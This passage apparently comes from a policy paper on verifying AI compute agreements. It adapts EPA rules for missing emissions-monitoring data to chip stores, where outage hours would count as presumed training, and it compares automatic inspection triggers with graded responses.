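| At least 95 percent | Up to 24 hours: average of the readings before and after | At least a high recent reading (90th percentile) |
| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the readings before and after | At least a higher recent reading (95th percentile) |
| 80 to 90 percent | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80 percent | Highest possible value | Highest possible value |

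Plants have to account for their emissions under trading schemes, so an overestimate costs them money. EPA says this gives them an incentive to keep gaps short. The penalty applies automatically, without anyone having to accuse the plant of anything.

The numbers would be much too generous for chips. Availability of 95 percent allows 438 hours of outages a year, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents running where they are stored to do more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But the method would still apply. Inspectors could assume that every chip was used for training during any unobserved hour and deduct that computation from the store's allowance.

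One advantage of a single cutoff is that everyone can see whether a gap has exceeded it. In a graded system, the operator can dispute each step, such as whether the video was clear enough or whether a visit is necessary. After a hundred innocent calls, inspectors may also start to treat the call as a formality. These problems are worst when the operator belongs to a powerful country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that countries tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a violator has a great power behind it. They propose that unusual readings trigger inspections automatically, so no country has to make an accusation.

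However, the parties could set an automatic trigger for each step instead of a single cutoff. The eight-hour visit would then go ahead unless monitoring had returned, even if the operator had a convincing explanation. They could let inspectors respond sooner, but not later. The final step would still need a fixed time based on how quickly someone could remove racks, train a model on them and return them, because past accidental outages don't change how long that would take.
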